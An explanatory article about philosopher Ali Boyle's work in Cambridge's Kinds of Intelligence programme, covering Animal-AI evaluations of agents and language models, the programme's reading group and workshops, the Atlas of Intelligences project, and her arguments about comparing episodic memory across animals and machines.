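# Ali Boyle and the Kinds of Intelligence Programme at Cambridge

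## What is the Kinds of Intelligence programme, and what was Ali Boyle's place in it?

Ali Boyle is a philosopher of cognitive science who writes about nonhuman minds, from animals to artificial agents. Until 2022 she was a Senior Research Fellow in Kinds of Intelligence, a Cambridge research programme that studies intelligence by comparing humans, other animals and machines. She did philosophical research there on how to compare very different minds, and on memory in animals and AI. She also helped to run the programme's events and led the Atlas of Intelligences, a planned guide to research on intelligence from many disciplines.

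The programme belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at the University of Cambridge with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, also at Cambridge, CFI is funded by a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust and aims to help people make the best of AI over the coming decades. Most of its work is ethics, policy and social research, while Kinds of Intelligence studies what intelligence is.

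Computers already beat people at many tasks, but intelligence is hard to define. This makes it hard to judge whether and when anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives the programme's ultimate aim on its page *Kinds of intelligence* as "mapping the space of possible intelligences – biological, artificial, and hybrid". The centre argues that such a map would let people predict AGI's development more accurately and better assess its benefits and risks.

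CFI does not explain how a map would improve a forecast, but the programme's experiments suggest an answer. Some abilities usually occur together in animals. A rat that can run to a piece of food can generally also get round an obstacle on the way. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Animal-AI Environment* that a machine can have one of these abilities without the other. A forecaster who knows that a program is brilliant at chess therefore has little evidence about whether it could find a ball behind a sofa.

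Much of the programme's method comes from comparative cognition, the scientific comparison of mental capacities across species. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, a toddler and a dog may both go round to fetch it. Both may know that the ball still exists and where it must be, or the dog may have learned only that running round the sofa tends to lead to a ball. Comparative psychologists try to design experiments in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

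Konstantinos Voudouris, a psychologist in the programme, retells an 1892 anecdote about a cat that opened a latched door by hanging from the handle and pressing down the thumb-piece. The cat could probably open a slightly different door if she understood the latch, but probably not if she had learned the trick by trial and error. In *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, Voudouris applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which the programme treats as "another kingdom of species". Boyle also works on both animals and artificial agents, a field the LSE called "comparative cognitive science" when it announced her appointment.

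At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Boyle came to concentrate on episodic memory, the memory of events one has experienced. Remembering how the rain started during the speeches at a friend's wedding, and where one was standing, is episodic memory, whereas knowing that the wedding was in June is factual knowledge. Researchers dispute whether any other animal has episodic memory, a question that suits Boyle's interests. CFI's biography of her describes her subject as areas where scientists disagree sharply about nonhuman minds despite having the same evidence.

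### The people, the money and Boyle's dates

An early staff list from the University of Cambridge shows that the programme's members came from several disciplines. Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, was programme director. The postdoctoral researchers were Henry Shevlin and Karina Vold, both philosophers, in Cambridge, and Matthew Crosby at Imperial. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial, also worked at the AI company DeepMind. Lucy Cheke came from psychology and José Hernández-Orallo from computer science in Valencia. The list names two funders, the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

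Crosby was the lead author on the 2019 competition that made animal-style tests available to AI developers, and Hernández-Orallo brought long experience of measuring machine intelligence. Cheke studies memory in animals, children and adults, so her work is the closest in the group to Boyle's topic. Shevlin founded the programme's reading group and organised several of its conferences, according to a CV (Shevlin 2024). The philosophers also wrote with each other and with Crosby. The same CV lists two short papers from 2019, one by Shevlin and Halina on taking care when applying rich psychological terms to AI, and one by Shevlin, Vold, Crosby and Halina on the limits of machine intelligence.

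The directorship has changed hands more than once. OECD's *Lucy Cheke*, a speaker's biography from 2022, lists Cheke as director. Shevlin held the post from April 2023 to June 2026, according to a later CV, Shevlin (2026). In April 2026 the student newspaper Varsity reported, in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*, that Shevlin would join Google DeepMind in May and keep a part-time role at CFI. By June 2026 he had a co-director, John Burden, a computer scientist who works on AI evaluation. CHIA's *John Burden*, a page of Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, lists Burden as co-director, so he would be in sole charge after June 2026 unless CFI has since appointed someone alongside him. Hernández-Orallo, now CFI's Director of Research, also co-leads the CAPAIBLE Lab, a group within the programme, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*.

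Boyle arrived after the founding group. She took her BA, MPhil and PhD in philosophy at Cambridge, then held a research fellowship at Trinity Hall, one of its colleges, before moving to CFI. For part of her time there, until December 2021, she held a joint post with the Center for Science and Thought at the University of Bonn, which lists her as a research associate with a CFI postal address.

The official biographies do not give the month she started at CFI. She is not on the early staff list, which must date from between 2017, when Shevlin and Vold arrived, and 2020, when Vold's fellowship ended. The earliest date CFI's biography gives for her time at the centre is December 2021, but she had clearly been there for some time by then. In 2022 she was a Senior Research Fellow, and that September she became an Assistant Professor at the London School of Economics. She is now an Associate Professor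 there and leads a separate project on whether episodic memory is uniquely human, according to her LSE profile.

### Animal tests for machines

Meanwhile, Boyle's colleagues were building Animal-AI, a virtual environment in which artificial agents take tests adapted from animal psychology. Boyle suggested using it to check the tests that psychologists give to animals, but she did not co-write the paper that introduced it, the report on its competition, or the later studies with children and language models.

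The environment is a simulated, fenced square arena. A computer program receives a picture of what lies in front of a small ball-shaped agent, and can move the agent forwards or backwards or turn it. Green and yellow balls stand in for food. Experimenters can combine walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to copy the apparatus of an animal laboratory, and can switch off the lights.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Animal-AI Olympics tests AI on intelligence tasks for crows and chimps*, Crosby explained the reason for borrowing from animal research. When an animal gets food out of an apparatus, researchers want to know whether it has worked out how the apparatus works or is repeating a pattern it learned by trial and error. AI developers rarely asked this about their programs. They usually tested a program on the same game they had trained it on, or a close variation.

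A small experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows what this can hide. They trained one agent on mazes of a single two-by-two design and another on arenas with growing numbers of randomly placed walls. On new two-by-two mazes, the first agent succeeded 99% of the time and the second 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had seen, the scores were 41% and 39%, so almost all of the first agent's lead came from skill at one sort of maze.

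The cylinder task is a good example of what the programme took from psychology. Food lies inside a transparent tube whose open ends are off to the sides, so the animal sees the food through the wall. To succeed, the animal must resist going straight for the food, which the wall blocks, and instead move away from it towards one end of the tube and go in there. In the Animal-AI version, the agent passes if it reaches the food before time runs out.

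In 2019 the team turned 300 such tasks into a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Each task had three slightly different versions, making 900 tests in all. Sixty teams worked for four months with full access to the arena and its objects, and could train their agents however they liked, but they never saw the tests (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020, *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*). Teams that submitted an agent learned little more than how many tests it had passed. Hiding the tests copies a practice from animal research, where scientists often count only an animal's first encounter with a new problem.

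Crosby and colleagues compared the entries with a very simple hand-coded agent that steered towards food-coloured pixels and away from danger-coloured ones. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in eight of the twelve categories. The middle column averages only the entries that beat the simple agent overall.

| Type of task | Simple agent | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (reach food, avoid hazards) | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
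| Y-mazes (choose between two visible options) | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours, including the cylinder | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Spatial elimination (work out where food must be) | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence (food goes out of sight) | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity (pick the larger amount) | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

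The entries learned skills that the simple agent lacked, such as going round an obstacle. But they failed most of the harder tests, and the average entry did no better than the pixel-follower on numerosity.

Low scores have to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the tests of support and gravity, the average entry did worse than the simple agent. When Crosby and colleagues looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that many failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, presumably because they had trained with food on the floor. Their scores are therefore only weak evidence that they knew nothing about gravity, though that may be true.

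The winning entry, by Denys Makoviichuk, raises the opposite worry. He gave his agent a small reward for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps. This was sensible engineering, but it makes the agent's success with ramps weaker evidence that it understood what they are for.

### Children, newer agents and language models

Beyret and colleagues had written that human performance on the tests was close to 100%, but nobody had checked this properly until Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) published *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*. They turned 40 of the tasks into an online game, gave it to 52 children aged six to ten, and compared the children with 30 of the competition's AIs. The two groups did similarly at basic navigation, but the children were significantly better at detours, spatial elimination and object permanence. Both groups did poorly on tool use.

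That last result challenges the assumption that the tests are easy for people. A task that a crow can solve with real objects may be harder on a screen, and if children fail it too, an AI's failure no longer shows a gap between machines and humans. The paper anticipates this problem and borrows the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of exaggerating what humans can do when comparing them with other minds.

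A later version of the environment added buttons, food dispensers and, for young players, a choice of playing as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, used it to test newer learning methods, and a journal published the work in February 2025. One experiment copied the classic box in which a rat presses a lever for food. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent trained with PPO, a standard method of this kind, never learned to press the button when it practised only on the full task. When it practised on a series of easier stages first, it completed some versions of the task but still did no better overall than an agent moving at random. Dreamer-v3, a more recent method, learned the task with or without the easier stages, and did better with them.

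On the full set of 900 tests, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, the random agent 60th and PPO 61st. These results are disappointing because both learning agents had practised on one version of every task in the test set, an advantage the 2019 competitors did not have. But the methods may not have reached their limit. The two best entries of 2019 also used forms of PPO, with custom designs and training, and Voudouris and colleagues expected that more training or a better sequence of lessons would raise the scores. Three levels, on causal reasoning, object permanence and numerosity, were hard for every agent and for the children.

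The programme has also tested language models in the arena. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three models of that year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same 40 tasks the children had played. The models received a picture and replied with short commands such as "go" and "turn" followed by a number. They passed some of the simplest tests and very few of the harder ones, and the children outperformed them. Showing the models a worked example first made no notable difference.

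It is difficult to say how much of this was a failure to reason about objects. The models got only one new picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned all the way round could miss food lying to one side. They often lined up with the food almost correctly and then slid past it. They also had at most 30 turns per task, a limit the children did not face. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been a bigger obstacle than reasoning on some tests. The models are also more than two years old, so their scores should not be assumed to apply to models from 2026.

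### RECOG-AI

RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence) was a two-year project, from 2021 to 2023, on the problem of separating one ability from another in a single score. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it, and Cheke, Burden and Hernández-Orallo all worked on it. Voudouris explains the approach with the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on many roads, some foggier and some with more bends. A single pass rate gives little idea of how the car will do on a foggy, winding road. If the engineers also record how foggy and how winding each test was, they can estimate the car's ability to cope with each, and use the two estimates to predict how it will do in new conditions.

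Hernández-Orallo and others have since applied a similar idea to language models, in a study published in Nature in April 2026. It rates tasks on 18 dimensions, including attention and reasoning, and builds a profile of each model from the demands it can meet. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that these profiles predict success and failure on unfamiliar tasks. The study also helps clarify the long argument over whether AI can reason, because tests that seemed to contradict each other demanded very different amounts of reasoning.

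## What did Boyle organise and lead at Cambridge?

Boyle ran the programme's reading group and, with Shevlin, organised its third conference, which became a series of online workshops because of the pandemic. She also led the Atlas of Intelligences, which seems not to have gone beyond an initial study.

### The reading group

In the autumn of 2019 Shevlin was the group's only convener, according to CFI's *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group (Michaelmas 2019)*. By January 2020 Boyle had become the main convener, with Shevlin in support. CFI's *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group (2020)* lists nine meetings that term, and at five of them the guest was an author of the paper under discussion. It lists the first four meetings under comparative cognition and the other five under AI.

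Benjamin Farrar, a psychologist who had written *The illusion of science in comparative cognition* with Ljerka Ostojić, was the guest at the end of January. They argue that common practices in the field, such as testing very few animals and rarely publishing failures, can make an idea look well supported whether or not it is true.

The following week the group turned to the philosopher Alexander Bird, who has a less damning explanation of why so many published results fail when other scientists repeat the experiments. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which only 100 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the real effects and give false alarms for 5% of the false ideas, they will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so more than a third of their positive results will be wrong even if everyone has worked carefully. Boyle has also written about replication in animal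 research.

The AI half of the term began with *On the measure of intelligence*, by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. Someone who picks up a card game in ten minutes may play no better than a program that has played a million games, but on Chollet's measure the person is much more intelligent. Comparative psychologists care about an animal's first attempt at a new problem for a similar reason.

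Each half of the term also included a reading on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that may lack them. The January text was about animal minds and the February one about AI. Chimpanzees and humans have a recent common ancestor, which is some reason to expect similar mental processes behind similar behaviour. That inference is riskier for a computer program, which has no such ancestry.

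By spring 2021 the group was meeting online. In *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group*, Boyle and Shevlin (2021) invited anyone interested to five fortnightly meetings between May and July. Hernández-Orallo agreed to join the first meeting, on his paper about testing machine intelligence without human judges.

The meeting on 9 June paired a paper from each field. Stephen Lea and colleagues had reviewed what researchers mean by "behavioural flexibility" in animals, which can include changing approach when the old one stops working. Sebastian Risi and Julian Togelius had written about generating new game levels automatically, so that a program in training cannot succeed by memorising a few. Both papers are about coping with the unfamiliar, which had also been the difficulty in the programme's own maze experiment.

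The final paper, by Tobias Starzak and Russell Gray, was about what they call the "animal cognition war" between those who credit some animals with a humanlike understanding of cause and effect and those who think only humans have it. Starzak and Gray suggest replacing this yes-or-no question with three dimensions on which species can differ by degrees. The paper fits Boyle's own work, which is about disagreements of this kind.

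### The conferences and workshops

The programme held two conferences before Boyle became an organiser. Halina, Shevlin and Vold convened the first in June 2018, where philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers discussed questions such as how to assess intelligence in non-human systems (CFI's *Varieties of Mind Conference* lists all the questions). The second, *Machine Minds*, was in June 2019. According to CFI's *Kinds of Intelligence 2.0* (2018), it had a day each for artificial consciousness, generality in animals and AI, and the use of AI to enhance human intelligence, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a public lecture the day before it began.

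Boyle and Shevlin organised the third, *Cognitive Science Beyond the Human*, for four days in June 2020 at Murray Edwards College. Halina (2020) sent out the call for abstracts, *Kinds of Intelligence 3*, that February. Its topics included what intelligence is, how to measure or classify its different forms, and what AI researchers could learn from philosophy, psychology and biology about building smarter machines. Others were how to determine whether an animal or an AI is conscious, has emotions or understands what others are thinking, the ethics of dealing with non-human intelligences, and how the philosophy of science could help both animal research and machine learning.

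The twelve invited speakers included the biologist Andrew Barron, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and Feryal Behbahani, an AI researcher at DeepMind. The organisers also planned a prize for the best talk by someone early in their career.

When the pandemic came, CFI postponed the conference to the summer of 2021 (*Kinds of Intelligence 3*, 2020). The organisers kept reviewing abstracts and promised places at the rescheduled conference to the invited speakers and everyone whose abstract they accepted. But in 2021 CFI replaced the conference with three free online workshops. Seven of the twelve original speakers were on the programme for the first two.

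Shevlin and Boyle (2021), in *Kinds of Intelligence Workshop 1*, announced the June workshop, which opened with a symposium on emotional intelligence. Zanna Clay spoke on what we can learn from great apes about the origins of empathy, John Danaher on loving and hating robots, and Julia Haas on "the evaluative mind". The philosopher Carl Craver then gave a keynote, "Remembering and witnessing", on a subject close to Boyle's work on memory.

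Gopnik gave the other keynote, on exploring, exploiting and caring. A bird that has found a good bush can keep feeding there (exploiting) or look for a better one (exploring), and a program that learns from rewards faces the same kind of choice. Gopnik has long argued that human childhood is a period for exploring.

Shevlin and Boyle also signed the announcement of the September workshop, *Kinds of Intelligence 2* (2021). The workshop's symposium was on communication. Richard Moore spoke first, about "pragmatic inferences" in great apes. A listener makes a pragmatic inference when she uses the situation to work out what a speaker means. For example, if a guest says the room is cold, the host may infer that the guest would like the window closed. Diana Maynard then spoke about the language of social media, and Stephen Neale about the difficulty of identifying hate speech, where context can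 also change what a sentence means.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave the September keynote, on the possibility that consciousness has borderline cases. Baldness has such cases, since some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. If consciousness has them too, the question in the 2020 call about whether an animal or AI is conscious may sometimes have no yes-or-no answer. The next day, David Gamez proposed a universal measure of intelligence based on prediction, and Charles Rathkopf spoke about deep neural networks.

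The third workshop took place on 25 and 26 November. The speakers included the philosopher Heather Browning, who works on animal welfare; the comparative psychologist Amalia Bastos; and Voudouris, from the programme. CFI (2021) announced the workshop in the programme's name without naming an organiser, but Boyle and Shevlin probably ran it too, since it belonged to the series that replaced their conference.

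### The Atlas of Intelligences

Research on intelligence is spread across psychology, neuroscience, biology, anthropology, philosophy and AI. Few people can keep up with all of these fields, which sometimes use the same word differently. Psychologists use "attention" to mean roughly the ability to concentrate on some things and ignore others, while in a language model it is a calculation that determines how much each word affects the processing of the others. A reader who knows only one meaning could badly misunderstand a paper that uses the other.

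The Atlas was meant to make this research easier to find and understand. CFI describes it as a single resource, accessible to everyone, that would collect and synthesise work from all these disciplines. Its subjects would include people, magpies, hagfish, bacteria, bee colonies and machines, and it would cover many types of intelligence, including social, moral and collective intelligence.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the programme's main funders, paid for the project. Boyle was leading it in May 2022, when the LSE announced her appointment. CFI's *Ali Boyle* calls her "a Project Lead", so she may not have been the only one.

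The team first checked whether people needed such a resource. They asked potential users what difficulties they had accessing research on intelligence and what would help. *The Atlas of Intelligences*, a white paper, reported the results. Boyle wrote it with her programme colleagues Cheke and Halina; Stephen Cave, CFI's director; and Kensy Cooperrider, a cognitive scientist from outside CFI.

### An earlier atlas

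Boyle's project shared its name with an earlier one at CFI, the "atlas of intelligence" that Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues proposed in *Mapping Intelligence* (2018). The earlier atlas was quite different from Boyle's. It was to be a shared database of measurements from which users could draw maps of the minds they wanted to compare. The paper's sixteen authors included Halina, Cheke, Cave, Shevlin, Crosby and Hernández-Orallo, but not Boyle.

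Bhatnagar and colleagues were dissatisfied with how people compared AI with animals. Researchers talked about building a machine with the intelligence of a rat without saying which of a rat's abilities they meant. The atlas would compare the rat's whole profile of abilities with the machine's.

Existing maps of minds tended to be either broad or well supported by data. Shanahan had charted a huge range of minds by how humanlike and how conscious they are, but he had positioned them by judgement. Esther Herrmann and colleagues had given a long series of tests to only three species: human children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Their scores could be plotted as skill with physical problems against skill with social ones.

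Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted to combine an inventory of intelligent systems, a catalogue of tests and a store of results to get both breadth and data. Researchers from many fields would contribute. Users would choose their own dimensions, since there is no agreement about which abilities matter most. For example, someone could plot memory against energy use and see where crows, monkeys and robots fell.

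The inventory was to include plants, extinct animals, old computer programs, people with technological aids, swarms and corporations. It could also include fictional minds, for speculation. Bhatnagar and colleagues hoped that gaps in the maps would lead people to ask whether minds that would fill them could exist. They also thought a map could be useful in ethics by revealing whether people treat two creatures differently despite similar measured traits.

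They wanted to stop using humans as the standard of comparison. AI researchers often report a program's score as a percentage of the human score, which puts humans at 100% on every chart. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Such charts can also hide differences in how the score was achieved. For example, a program may match a person at a video game only after vastly more practice.

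The greatest difficulty was finding tests whose results mean the same thing across species and machines. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledged that few existed, and the programme's later work with Animal-AI shows that they are hard to make. If a database listed the children's tool-use scores from that work without explanation, readers could think that children cannot use tools.

Like Boyle's team, Bhatnagar and colleagues surveyed possible users in AI, animal cognition, psychology, philosophy, design and other fields. The response was generally positive, but they did not take this as proof that their plan was right, and concentrated on the more critical comments. This was wise, because it is easy to welcome a free resource, but this one would have depended on researchers doing the work of adding their data.

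Boyle's Atlas avoided the worst of the measurement problem, because a guide to the research can describe the different ways biologists study problem-solving in bees and computer scientists study it in software without putting bees and software on the same scale. It would still have taken a lot of work to write summaries that specialists trusted and outsiders could follow, and to revise them as each field moved on, which in AI can mean every few months. The Atlas would also have been less of a map in the programme's sense, since the 2018 database was designed to show where different minds lie in relation to each other, whereas the Atlas would have helped people find their way around the research on them.

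### Did anyone build the Atlas?

The Atlas appears not to have been made. On its project page, CFI calls the survey a "first step" and asks readers to watch for announcements, but the only result there is the white paper. CFI's programme page still describes the Atlas as something the team wants to make.

CFI does not explain why the project went no further. One reason may be that Boyle, who led it, moved to London in September 2022. The project may also have lacked money, if the Templeton grant covered only the initial study. Boyle seems to have turned to other work, since her current LSE profile describes her research on memory and animal minds and does not mention the Atlas.

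## How did Boyle argue that unlike minds should be compared?

Boyle wanted to know why scientists who accept the same evidence still disagree about whether an animal or a machine has some human ability, and how they could settle these disagreements. In 2020 she thought the disputes were partly about words, and that researchers could settle them only by considering their purposes. By 2023 she argued that many of these questions have factual answers, provided researchers first say what they are trying to explain.

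### What do scrub jays remember?

Scrub jays hide food and return for it later. In an experiment published in 1998, the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test the birds' memory. They let jays hide wax worms, a favourite food, in one side of a tray of sand, and peanuts in the other. The birds had already learned that worms are still fresh after 4 hours but have rotted after 124. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand, so that the birds could not use sight or smell to decide where to search.

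Most of the jays went first to the worm side 4 hours after hiding the worms, but all of them went first to the peanut side after 124 hours. Another group had never found a rotten worm, because the experimenters always swapped in fresh ones. These birds still went for the worms after the long delay, so the first group had probably not just forgotten where the worms were.

The jays seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory because, as Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) explain in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, researchers cannot tell from behavioural tests what remembering feels like to a bird. Boyle is more hopeful, arguing in *The impure phenomenology of episodic memory* (2020) that mentally reliving an event has an objective side, which researchers can look for in behaviour. For example, they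 can test whether an animal represents the order in which things happened.

A researcher can accept the results of the jay experiment and still doubt that the birds have episodic memory. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that people can know where and when the founders signed the Declaration of Independence, though nobody alive remembers it. A jay might likewise know that the worms on the left are rotten without remembering hiding them.

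Better experiments could answer this doubt. Zentall describes one in which researchers taught rats to report which of a series of smells had come third from last. Later the rats looked for food under scented lids in a maze, and the researchers unexpectedly asked them the same question. All the rats chose the right smell, although they had no reason to memorise the order. Zentall considers this strongly suggestive of episodic memory.

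Other doubts are harder to answer by experiment. *Episodic Memory in Animals* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) discusses the philosopher Nazım Keven's view that human episodic memories are structured like a story, in which one thing leads to another. If a jay remembered pushing a worm into the sand, but only as an isolated scene, Keven would count this as a simpler "event memory". An optimist can reply that we would still call a person's vivid snapshot of a scene an episodic memory, even if it had no story around it.

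These two researchers could agree about everything the jay does, and even about what goes on in its head. They disagree about how far a memory can differ from a typical human one and still be episodic. Boyle calls the doubter a "kind sceptic", because the doubt is about whether the bird's memory is the same kind of thing as ours.

### The talks of 2020

Boyle discussed kind scepticism in a talk at Cambridge in January 2020, *Nonhuman episodic memory, scepticism and psychological kinds*. Researchers still largely disagreed about whether any animal has episodic memory, despite about 20 years of research and many apparently positive results in a wide range of species. Boyle suggested that optimists and kind sceptics draw the boundary of episodic memory in different places. She argued that only pragmatic considerations, not the objective structure of the world, could show which boundary was right.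 The dispute was "in a sense terminological", but it mattered because it raised the question of what the research was for.

Boyle and Brown use an analogy with hearts to help explain the problem. A fish's heart has two chambers, a frog's has three and a person's has four. Biologists count all of them as hearts, so a difference between two species does not prove that they lack a shared trait. But some differences do matter, and it is hard to say in advance which differences between a jay's memory and a person's matter in this way.

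That May, in a talk for the LSE called *Don't Ask*, Boyle extended the argument to AI. She introduced the term "classificatory questions" for questions about whether a nonhuman system has the same cognitive capacity as humans. Some researchers wanted to stop asking them. Boyle thought they were worth asking, but only when the answer would serve a further theoretical interest. On this view, there is little point in asking whether mice have episodic memory just to know the answer. A scientist who wants to use mice to understand human memory loss has a better reason to ask, and that reason helps determine which similarities count.

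In the chapter *Episodic memory in animals*, Boyle (2022) argued for pluralism, the view that whether animals have episodic memory depends on the scientific context of the question.

### Questions about natural kinds

Boyle makes the argument most fully in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, which the philosophy journal Noûs published in October 2023, a year after she moved to the LSE. She had presented early versions at Cambridge and elsewhere, but the paper lists only the LSE as her institution. A UK government research fellowship supported the work.

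Boyle begins by showing how common these disputes are. Rats will free a cagemate from a trap, sometimes even when this disadvantages them, and some researchers conclude that they have empathy. Sceptics reply that the rats may have another motive. They want evidence that rats respond specifically to the cagemate's distress, and would even move away if that helped. Optimists object that people would fail this test too, since we sometimes hug an upset friend who does not want to be touched.

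Her AI example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators agreed that one of its decisive moves was one no human would have played, and many called the move creative. Halina, Boyle's colleague at Cambridge, had pointed out that AlphaGo searches through possible moves in a way that resembles imagining scenarios, which supports the optimists. But AlphaGo could not apply its skill even to a slightly altered version of Go, and a sceptic may think creativity must be more general.

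Boyle expects that in many cases these people disagree about more than the meaning of "empathy" or "creative". To check, she borrows a test from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to forbid the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains.

Boyle proposes treating the question of whether jays have episodic memory as a question about natural kinds. Gold is a natural kind, whereas kitchen utensils are a group that people find convenient. Members of a natural kind can be artificial, as laboratory-made diamonds are, so the proposal does not exclude machines from the start.

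Boyle takes her account of natural kinds from the philosopher P. D. Magnus. On his view, a category is a natural kind if scientists working on some subject could not explain and predict things as successfully without it. The rash, fever and aches of chickenpox, for example, tend to occur together because one virus causes them all, so a doctor who recognises the disease from some of its symptoms can predict others. Episodic memory might likewise be a group of abilities that occur together because the same mechanism produces them. Other kinds may depend on shared ancestry, as the forelimbs of vertebrates do.

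The question about the jays then becomes a factual one. Researchers can investigate whether the birds' memory has the same group of features as ours and whether those features occur together for the same reason.

### Why the disagreements last

Magnus also holds that a natural kind is always a kind for some scientific domain, meaning a particular collection of objects and phenomena. Boyle illustrates this with the bears of Alaska's ABC islands, an example she takes from the philosopher Henry Taylor. These bears descend from both polar bears and brown bears, and can have fertile offspring with either. They are brown and adapted to the same surroundings as brown bears. A geneticist therefore has reason to count them as polar bears, while an ecologist has reason not to. Each is right about a different domain, which Boyle calls "domain mismatch".

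She thinks domain mismatch is especially common in research on other minds. Scientists first described most mental abilities in humans, and their descriptions are often too narrow for anything else. For example, mental simulation in humans depends heavily on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that cuttlefish and AlphaGo both lack. Using the human description would rule out both of them before any research began. Anyone who seriously asks whether a cuttlefish can simulate events must have a broader category in mind, but people rarely say how broad.

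Researchers also compare minds for different reasons. Boyle works through several of these for empathy, and the same reasoning applies to the jays. A medical researcher needs an animal whose memory depends on biological mechanisms like ours. Someone tracing the origins of human memory wants to know what we inherited from our ancestors, so a similar ability that evolved separately in birds would not count. That ability would be an ideal case for a biologist studying how distant species arrive at similar solutions. All three could ask whether jays have episodic memory and correctly give different answers.

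Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same purpose, because scientists are still unsure what many human abilities are. One example is insight, the sudden solution of a problem after being stuck. Psychologists have looked for insight in animals for a century, assuming that it involves a special way of solving problems. But the "aha!" feeling may just be an emotional reaction to finding an answer by ordinary means. If so, some researchers will say that insight does not exist, others that the word covers several different processes, and others that insight is real but is only the feeling. Whether a pigeon can have insight depends on which view is right.

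Finally, natural kinds can have vague boundaries. Two brains may carry out the same steps with quite different circuits, and whether they have the same mechanism depends on how much detail a scientist needs. There may also be borderline cases that no further evidence would settle.

Boyle advises asking both sides why they want to know. If neither has a particular domain in mind, the question is too vague to answer, and they should choose a domain before going on. If they have different domains in mind, they may both be right. If they have the same domain in mind, they probably have a real disagreement, and the right experiment could often show that one of them is wrong.

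Boyle does not recommend inventing a separate word for each domain. People would quarrel over who kept the familiar word, and new words would hide the connection between categories that scientists found while trying to explain the same thing.

### Two objections

Some researchers, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, would rather study minds from the bottom up, by dividing an ability into its component mechanisms and finding out which of them each species has. Jays might share some of the mechanisms behind human episodic memory and lack others, and researchers wouldn't have to decide whether jays have episodic memory.

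Boyle agrees that mechanisms matter, but she doubts that focusing on them avoids the problem. Researchers cannot list the components of episodic memory without some idea of what it is, and they often disagree about that. Scientists in different domains may also divide it into different components. And it can be as hard to tell whether a bird and a person share a mechanism as whether they share an ability.

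Her reply is most convincing when a discovery about one species has to inform work on another. As Boyle and Brown point out, research on dementia treatments in rodents is useful only if the treatments have similar effects in people. A list of mechanisms does not help much in judging this until someone decides which similarities matter. The reply is weaker when nobody needs the comparison. A biologist could discover how jays keep track of the age of their food without asking whether they have episodic memory. Boyle's condition in *Don't Ask*, that the question must serve some further interest, seems to allow for this.

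Other reformers, including Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos and colleagues, propose studying an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. If jays and people made the same peculiar mistakes, that would be better evidence of a shared process than if both merely passed a test. But a sceptic about kinds could still ask how many shared mistakes are enough to show that the process is the same.

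The other objection is to the link between natural kinds and domains. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall worries that if a category is natural only relative to a field of research, then what is natural depends on scientists' interests, and natural kinds are as much a matter of human convenience as the category of kitchen utensils.

Boyle replies that our interests determine which domains we study, but not what we find there. Living things would exist even if nobody studied them, and anyone who wanted to explain them would still need the category of cuttlefish. In her January 2020 talk, she said that the structure of the world could not settle the dispute about episodic memory. In the Noûs paper, she argues that it can, but only after someone has chosen a domain.

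This rebuts the charge that any answer is as good as any other, but it does not fully explain what makes something a domain. On Magnus's definition, almost any collection of things might qualify. A sceptic could choose a domain that includes only human memory, which would exclude the jays by definition. Boyle could say that this sceptic has changed the subject, because the original question was about a category that might include both birds and people. But she accepts that it is hard to specify in advance which animals such a category should include.

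### When is a repeated experiment a success?

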